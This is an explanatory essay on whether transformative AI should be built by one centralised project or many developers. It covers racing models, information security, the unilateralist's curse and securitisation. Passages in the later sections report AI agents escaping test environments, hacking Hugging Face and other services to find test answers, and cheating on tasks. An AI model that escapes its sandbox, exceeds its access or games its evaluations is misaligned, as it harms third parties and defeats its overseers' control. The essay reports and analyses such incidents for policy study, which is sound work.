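# Centralised or Distributed Development of Transformative AI, and the Risks of Securitisation

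## What is being compared, and what securitisation means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People disagree about whether one project or many should build it. In centralised development, a single project within a country, an alliance or the whole world builds the most capable systems. In distributed development, several independent developers work at or near the frontier, which is the level of the most capable current systems. The choice affects how hard developers race, how well they protect their systems from theft, and how much power the result gives to whoever controls it. It is also linked to securitisation, the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

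### The technology and its terms

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the term for planning. A system would qualify if it could do the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that set off such a change. It would also qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. Surveillance or autonomous weapons would count too if they became the main driver of such a change. A system can therefore be transformative even if it has large gaps in its abilities.

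Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people, though definitions differ in how much they require. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), requires a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The difference matters in practice because the draft treaty attached to MacAskill's paper has a deadline that depends on when AGI arrives. An expert committee would rule on the date if necessary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks.

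A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Producing the weights is expensive, but copying them costs very little by comparison, which is why theft matters so much in this debate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that a frontier training run in 2030 might need a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

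Some developers release the weights of their models for anyone to download. People often call these open-weight models "open source" even when the developer has withheld the training data and methods. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release.

### Four questions inside "centralised"

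People who argue about centralisation are often arguing about different questions. One is how many developers reach the frontier. Another is who owns them and who directs them, who may not be the same party. Others are whether a project is national or international, and whether those running it share the results widely or keep them.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) treats ownership of a project as half of its governance and the rules that governments impose as the other half. A government can have extensive control over a company without owning it. Private shareholders own the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin, for example, but the US government is its main buyer, grants or withholds security clearances, places its own staff in the factories, and can order the firm to put government work first. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*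 (2025) applies the same idea to AI. The president might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts, to bring AGI development into one project under direct government control. The result could be much the same as nationalisation, even though the government would not have to take ownership of the companies.

Five arrangements come up repeatedly in the debate. In simplified form, they answer the four questions like this:

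| Arrangement | Developers at the frontier | Owner and director | Reach | Who may use the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open development | Potentially many | Nobody controls a model after its release | Across borders | Anyone with the computing power |
| Competing companies | Several | Private owners, under ordinary regulation | National firms, selling abroad | Customers |
| Companies under close state direction | A few | Private owners; the state directs through contracts, clearances and orders | National | The state first, then those it permits |
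| One national project | One in the country | The state, or a company it closely directs | National | Whomever the government admits |
| One international project | One in an alliance or the world | Several governments, perhaps through contractors | International | Members, and others by agreement |

The rows of the table can overlap. Open development usually depends on a company that pays for the training and then publishes the weights, so it can exist alongside competition between closed developers. A national project may contain rival teams. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether an American project would be a single mega-project or several projects within one programme, and whether it would include other countries.

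The international row covers the widest range. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. MacAskill would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes in a coalition of democracies and require broader agreement for the largest decisions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project, while restrictions still apply to everyone outside it. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global communications satellite network. Bostrom points out that Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and other socialist countries from building a rival network. For a joint project to be the only one, governments must also prevent or absorb rival projects.

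A national project also represents fewer people than the word "public" suggests. The United States has about 4.2 per cent of the world's population and 26 per cent of its output, so even a perfectly democratic American project would leave most of humanity without a vote. Bostrom uses this point to defend companies with shareholders all over the world. He concedes that share ownership is itself very unequal, and his comparison is most persuasive against a project that belongs to a single state.

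In December 2026 the world is closest to the second row, with much of the first as well. American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. Chinese developers are some months behind and publish the best open-weight models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while the chipmaker Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face favour open ones. In mid-2025 Bostrom knew of no frontier effort operated by a national government or an international body, and there is no single national or international project now either.

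### Securitisation

A government that treats AI as an ordinary industry regulates it mostly in public, through hearings, courts and competition law. Once officials and voters come to see AI as a question of national survival, they may accept secrecy, emergency powers and restrictions on who may work where, all of which they would otherwise resist. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the usual comparison for a national AI project, and it operated under such measures. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that they knew little about it. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt had died.

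Scholars of international relations, who developed the theory of securitisation in the 1990s, use the term to describe how people come to accept something as a threat, whether or not the danger is real.

Securitisation is also distinct from centralisation. A state could regard AI as vital to its survival and still buy it from several companies, as it does with weapons. A single developer could also emerge without any security argument, if training became too expensive for a second one. Still, security is the most likely route to a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* starts from the expectation that the US government may seek more control as it becomes more aware of what AI means for national security, and treats a single project as the extreme end of the range of government control.

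### From one dominant actor to one western project

The debate began with an earlier book by Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014), which contrasts two kinds of world that might follow the arrival of superintelligence. In what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency makes the decisions that matter, while in a multipolar world power stays divided among many. A singleton could arise if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to dominate all others. Bostrom expected governments to take an interest before any actor gained such an advantage. They might nationalise a promising project or place it under international control, if they could identify one.

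In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes the strategy people tend to draw from the singleton scenario, which is to race to build the first self-improving AGI and hope it improves fast enough to cripple rivals who are only slightly behind. The outcome then depends entirely on whether that one system has good aims.

Bostrom contrasts kinds of world that could exist after superintelligence, while the choice between one project and many is about the work that leads up to it. The number of projects doesn't determine which kind of world follows. Competing companies could still produce a singleton if one of them pulled far enough ahead. *Superintelligence* also allows for a multipolar world that later becomes a singleton, through a second leap in technology or a treaty. A single project could also be under orders to share what it builds.

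By 2024 the argument had turned to specific institutions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a government-led AGI project, and a US congressional commission proposed one modelled on the Manhattan Project. That December, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked whether merging the western efforts would be a good idea. Their rough research note remains a useful overview of the considerations.

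Hadshar and Davidson imagine several western projects merging into one and ask what changes. There are fewer competitors, the merged project is bigger than any of the originals, and the attack surface may be smaller. They then examine how these changes affect racing, power concentration and information security.

They distinguish racing inside the West from racing with China. A merger would reduce racing inside the West, though perhaps by less than one would expect, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also sometimes improves safety, for instance when firms scrutinise each other's systems. The effect on racing with China could go either way. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead and so leave more room to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would matter most.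 But bureaucracy might cancel out the gain, and China might centralise in response. A project that politicians had justified as a race against China might also be politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

Centralisation would also have mixed effects on information security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government help. It would also be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might come sooner. If it grew large enough, its staff and buildings could give attackers more openings than the separate projects did. Hadshar and Davidson think the model weights would be harder to steal but attackers would have a stronger motive to steal them, and they do not know which effect is larger.

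They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no western rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and less commercial reason to sell its best systems to others. It would probably also work more closely with the government. They are unsure how much good project design could reduce this risk, but they doubt that written rules would restrain a project that had already become enormously powerful.

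Their verdict comes in two strengths. What they hold firmly is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess, which they hold loosely, is that it would probably do net harm, because of the concentration of power. They also list what would change their minds:

- only a single project can be made secure enough;
- regulation fails to restrain western companies;
- China cannot keep pace with a merged American effort;
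- someone designs checks on a single project that would really hold.

How they weigh the risks also affects their conclusion. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher could accept most of their analysis and reach the opposite conclusion.

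The note contains no formal model and little data, and it relies heavily on one assumption. Hadshar and Davidson expect China to speed up and to try harder to steal model weights if the West centralises. They therefore argue that a merger would do little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover or to improve America's chance of reaching AGI first. If China could not respond in that way, both would count as benefits of centralising.

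They answer the objection that the question is pointless because centralisation is bound to happen. They argue that rising costs push towards fewer developers, but not necessarily towards one, because two projects can split the revenue and both survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. A runaway leader is a more serious worry. They suggest that governments could limit its lead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

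The verdict also depends on the alternative. MacAskill, who writes for the same research organisation, tentatively ranks a project run by several democracies above both a purely American government project and regulated private companies. He shares the worry about concentrated power, and favours the multi-country project partly because its members would check one another. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

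*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, sketches eight futures by combining two degrees of centralisation with four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development halts. With several developers, the futures include a leading coalition of democracies, a second cold war and a "wild frontier". With one leading actor, they include renewed American primacy, Chinese dominance, an "AGI coup" and a war that stops development. The team tested and revised the scenarios in 26 interviews, chose them for their impact rather than their likelihood, and does not offer them as predictions. It calls the degree of centralisation a crucial determinant of the outcome, but the scenarios cannot establish this because they pair each degree with all four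 outcomes by design.

Pavel and colleagues at RAND also count actors across the world, whereas Hadshar and Davidson count only western projects. A world with one American and one Chinese national project is therefore centralised in Hadshar and Davidson's sense, but would belong among RAND's decentralised futures if the two projects were closely matched.

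## Competition between developers and care for safety

The usual argument for having fewer developers is that competition encourages haste, since a team that takes its time over safety may lose to one that does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Its results depend on a few strong assumptions, and much of the disagreement about merging developers is about whether those assumptions hold.

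### The racing model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster hurts everyone, and only the winner can cause one.

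Each team draws its capability at random from the range between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. So µ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 0.5, the widest possible gap in capability is worth half as much as what a team gains by dropping all its precautions, and if µ is 10, it is worth ten times as much.

The last variable is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it does not care who wins when e = 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

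Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains seε/µ. But there was already a 1/n chance that it would win, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The equilibrium is where the gain equals the cost:

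s = µ / (en), or full safety if µ is at least en.

An extra team usually makes things worse because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them. The gain from cutting corners stays the same, while the expected harm to the team shrinks. In this case, halving the enmity does exactly as much good as halving the number of teams.

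Armstrong and colleagues solve two more cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. At maximum enmity, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
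| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

When skill matters little, two teams are enough to make disaster likely, and three more add fairly little to the risk. The number of teams matters most in the middle rows of the table. At the bottom, five teams that know only their own capabilities are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks there and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five. At maximum enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 7.3.

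Knowing more about rivals can raise the risk because it shows teams when the race is close. Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety lower than the leader's by Δ, and it will find this worthwhile if the leader's safety is above Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore set its safety no higher than Δ/e, which is very low when the runner-up is close behind. A strong leader who cannot see the runner-up does not have this reason to cut safety. Even knowing one's own capability does some harm, because a team that learns it is weak also learns that it must take more risk to win.

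The risk can be higher, though, when teams know only their own capability than when they also know their rivals'. With two teams, and µ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, 67 per cent if each knows both capabilities, and 50 per cent if neither team knows even its own.

Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge. This conclusion follows almost directly from their assumptions. In the model, a team with no rival gains nothing by skimping on safety, and full precautions always work, so a single project has zero risk.

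### Testing the assumptions

In the original model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a better score only improves a competitor's odds. The size of the improvement depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is 0, all competitors are equally likely to win, whatever their scores. When it is 6, a competitor wins about 95 per cent of the time if its lead is half the score that full precautions would take away. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

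Risk generally rises with decisiveness, since developers have little reason to cut corners if it probably won't change the result. Luck also changes the finding about information. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, full knowledge of each other's capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6. Above that threshold, private knowledge is safer because of the danger of close races. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier models are largely refined and scaled-up versions of their predecessors, so present-day AI may well be above the threshold, although nobody has measured this.

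Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their historical example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible. Spending rose sharply, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that safety got a smaller share of the effort. Because they use the example to illustrate their model, it isn't an independent test.

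The incentive to race also depends on how much the winner gains over the loser. The original model partly allows for this through enmity, because a team that can lose and still do well has less reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, makes the size of the winner's advantage a variable. That advantage could be small because, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, rivals may copy or steal AI capabilities, or discover them independently. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for such a short lead.

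I would be a mistake to infer that short leads make a race safe.

Developers act on what they believe the prize to be, even if they are wrong. If several of them finish, each may cause a disaster, a possibility the original model excludes. When Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled the loser's work as risky too, both sides took less care, because each side's own carelessness was only part of the total danger. More projects can also raise the total risk. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 23 per cent.

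The assumption that safety always slows development is harder to judge. Abiri disputes it, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies report faster development under well-designed governance. Much of the research behind this argument concerns environmental regulation, which studies have generally found to have small effects on competitiveness. Firms may well save time by knowing the rules in advance, but holding back a finished model for three months of testing still delays its release by that long.

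The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. In practice, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes, even developers trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. The most optimistic developer will then tend to move first, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong about this.

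Finally, the model has no regulator. If a regulator could enforce a minimum level of safety on every team, the risk could never exceed 1 minus that minimum, however many teams took part. Licensing or regulation might therefore reduce the risk from racing without teams having to merge.

### Newer models and an experiment

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI, when it comes, is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. The reason, Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may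 as well race and hope to win.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same threshold. In a market with few firms, they can make AGI safer because each firm can invest in both speed and safety, but in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. These results give some support to consolidation, but in the model a cautious public project can also help without replacing private competitors, by leading them to behave more carefully.

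These results are about imagined firms, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a race experiment with human players. Han's earlier work with other colleagues used evolutionary models, in which strategies that earn more become more common, to study how incentives and regulation affect unsafe development. In the new experiment, pairs of players repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback, and the risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

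The results supported neither of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players took no less risk when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The first pattern is more robust, since the effect of position depended on what the player had just done, and in one version of the analysis being ahead had no significant effect.

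If the result carries over to companies, penalties for careless companies would do less than hoped unless they also changed what rivals did. It may well not carry over, because the players were not running companies, and an unsafe winner risked only their own prize, whereas a disaster in the model of Armstrong and colleagues hurts everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has language models play it. The models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's.

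A developer that falls behind may still be cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model of rival states, a state that is behind avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up, provided it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable.

### Races to the top

Competition can also push developers towards more safety. Firms scrutinise each other's systems. Forethought notes that they also have a motive to publish safety research to look more responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

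The racing model can be modified so that customers favour careful firms and a team regains half of the speed it loses by taking precautions. With two teams that know neither their own nor each other's capabilities, µ at 0.5 and maximum enmity, this lowers the probability of disaster from 75 to 50 per cent. If teams regain all of the lost speed, they have no reason to skimp on safety.

The weak point is the condition that customers can tell which developers are careful about safety. Customers soon notice when a model invents facts or deletes their files, but they can't easily tell when a developer has skipped a test for a rare, catastrophic failure. Most of the harm from such a failure would also fall on other people. Firms could help by disclosing more, but Lawfare notes that they have no clear business interest in revealing certain information about how they train their models, even though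 governments probably need it.

There is some evidence of the upward race. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Companies have also disclosed alarming things about their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. In September, a headline alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) mentioned a second escape and a second pause. So a leading company can stop for a while on its own, but both pauses followed a failure, and they don't show that a company would give up months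 of progress as a precaution.

Companies' own safety policies show more directly how competition can weaken safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that it would be adding little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

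Each clause is reasonable for a single company, since a firm that keeps its safeguards while a careless rival takes the market may protect nobody. But when several firms reason this way, the least careful one can set the standard for the rest. The clauses also weaken a mechanism that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found promising, in which one firm credibly commits to moving cautiously and its competitors respond by slowing down. However, a promise with an escape clause may be easier to believe than an unconditional one that would ruin the company if kept.

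### Why firms find it hard to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that Fortune (2026) describes as asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but whoever slows down alone risks losing. American companies and officials also feared that a slowdown at home would let China take the lead.

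Such statements are evidence of what insiders believe, but those insiders have interests at stake. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve them of pressure to sacrifice safety. This makes the appeals easier to believe, since a firm could make them out of self-interest.

On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Amodei wanted companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and wanted independent auditors to check their safety standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all publicly agreed that same day, Musk in a three-word reply (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

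Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint treats the exchange of 12 September as the main act of coordination and traces its beginnings to the July statement. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune adds that they do not object to companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

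Antitrust law treats rivals who agree to act alike differently from those who do so independently. Public expressions of support fall short of an agreement to delay particular models, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. But if there were such an agreement, safety might not be a valid legal defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

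The companies may lawfully slow down alone, but competition discourages this. Agreeing to slow down together would relieve the pressure, but they would risk a lawsuit. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested such agreements as a way out of a dangerous equilibrium. Even when one firm announces restraint and others follow, their behaviour resembles what the plaintiffs call collusion.

Amodei had anticipated this problem, and in the essay he asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least make them possible by issuing a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions are partly compatible. Companies can share test methods or submit to audits without agreeing on how fast to develop models, while an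 agreement about pace carries much more legal risk. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, so federal help looked uncertain.

A merged project would not need a waiver to coordinate its own teams. This is an advantage of centralisation, although the merger itself would need the government's approval or active support.

### Rivalry inside a single project

After a merger, teams may still compete for computing power, promotion and credit for the breakthrough, but they mind losing less because colleagues share in the project's success. In the racing model, a merger may therefore lower enmity more than it lowers the number of teams.

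In the model, bringing competing teams into one project would greatly reduce the risk of disaster but not necessarily eliminate it. With µ at 0.5, five separate companies with maximum enmity that know each other's capabilities face a 92 per cent risk. If they become colleagues and enmity falls to 0.1, the risk drops to 39 per cent. It would drop to zero if they knew nothing about anyone's capability, but people who work in the same project usually have a good idea of how the other teams are doing. A director could also order every team to meet the same safety standard, whereas separate companies would need a regulator to impose one.

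The director may be in a hurry too, especially if the project exists to beat a foreign rival. The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, yet Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller, who feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was very unlikely, though some members kept worrying until the first test was over. The project had set out to build a bomb before Germany did, but that test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, while the war with Japan continued.

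## Accidents, hasty releases and theft

A developer that feels no pressure from rivals can still make a mistake, and every extra project is another place where one can happen. If each of n projects has a probability p of causing a disaster, and their failures are independent of each other, the probability of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If five projects each carry a 2 per cent risk, their combined risk is 9.6 per cent. A single project is therefore safer than the five only if its own risk is below 9.6 per cent. It could be more than four times as accident-prone as any one of the five and still be safer than all five together.

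### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts projects, but the danger comes from particular steps, such as training a system far more capable than the last one or letting it work with less supervision. Merging projects reduces the risk only if it leads to fewer of these steps or makes them safer. If five developers would each have taken one such step and the merged project takes five equally risky ones, the merger has not reduced the risk.

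A single project is better placed to take fewer risks, because it can halt development with one decision. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that the project spend a lot of time and money finding out how hard it is to align AI systems more capable than people. The project would set measures of progress and could halt development if it was not on course to solve the problem in time. Five separate developers could each adopt the same plan, but if four stopped, the fifth could still go on.

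The calculation also assumes that one disaster is decisive, however many other projects succeed. That is reasonable if attack is much easier than defence, since a safe AI may then protect nobody even if it arrives three months before a dangerous one. But if other developers can adopt a successful safety method, extra projects also add chances of finding one. If five projects each had an independent 40 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 92 per cent of the time. The successful developer would have to share a commercially valuable method, though, and the others would have to adopt it before their own systems caused a disaster. This seems more realistic while developers can still contain most accidents than with superintelligence.

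Adding a project may also change the risk at the existing ones. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company wipes out what all of them stood to gain. In the main version of the model, the companies divide a fixed amount of risk between them, so adding companies raises the risk only by making them all compete harder. The modelled probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

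In another version, each company adds its own risk, as in the formula above. If the total risk for three companies is 75 per cent, the risk for each is 37 per cent, and five companies working at the same speed would have a total risk of 90 per cent. Companies may slow down as more of them join, but the total still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one company to five. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a scenario, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range, so the results indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

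### Failing together

Systems trained in similar ways may share a flaw. If all the risk in the first example came from one common cause, the five projects would fail together or not at all, and the total risk would be 2 per cent rather than 9.6. If half of each project's risk came from a common cause and half from its own mistakes, the total would be about 6 per cent, and a single project would be safer only if its risk were below that. Shared flaws therefore weaken the case for merging, but they also weaken the case for having several projects, because if all of them fail at once, no sound system is left to help with the recovery.

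In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from their test environment. The incident gives some idea of how developers' failures are related in practice. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had deliberately turned off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. They also used a handful of accounts on other online services.

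Hugging Face had no part in the test and no say in OpenAI's precautions, but it had to rebuild the affected systems, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal data but that there was no evidence of tampering with its public models.

In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed poor security practices at OpenAI (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes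 after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's reply. The news site The Decoder reports that agents at Anthropic had also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies. This suggests a common weakness, but the companies wouldn't necessarily all fail at once. The weakness raises the risk at each company, while the timing and the damage depend on local circumstances, such as how a company sets up a particular test. The chance of an accident may therefore grow with the number of projects much as it does in the formula, but with a higher p.

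The incident is also relevant to whether outsiders would notice a project's mistakes. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI, whose security team had also spotted unusual activity, identified its own models as the source five days later. Forethought worries that a single project would have no rivals able to expose its misconduct. Without such rivals, honest mistakes would also be harder to notice, particularly a flaw in a training method, which may have no visible effect outside the project until the system fails.

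Hugging Face isn't a frontier developer, so useful scrutiny doesn't have to come from a direct rival. But it did need a choice of capable models. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. If one project controlled access to every capable model, outsiders might need the project's permission to investigate it.

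### Releases that one actor can make alone

A developer may deliberately release a model or publish a dangerous method after careful thought, mistakenly believing that the world will benefit. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why such errors become more likely when several actors can each go ahead without the others.

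Suppose a release has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each actor estimates V with random error and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an actor goes ahead only when its error is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^5, or 58 per cent.

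All five actors in the example want what is best for everyone, and none of them is biased towards release. But the most optimistic of them decides for the rest, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought that a few could do little harm and brought them in, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

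Reducing the number of actors is one remedy. Another is to change the rule for deciding whether to release, and the same model can be used to compare such rules. The table applies it to a harmful release (V = −1) and an equally beneficial one (V = +1).

| Who can decide on a release | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One actor alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | Over 99% |
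| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five, unanimously | 0.01% | 42% |

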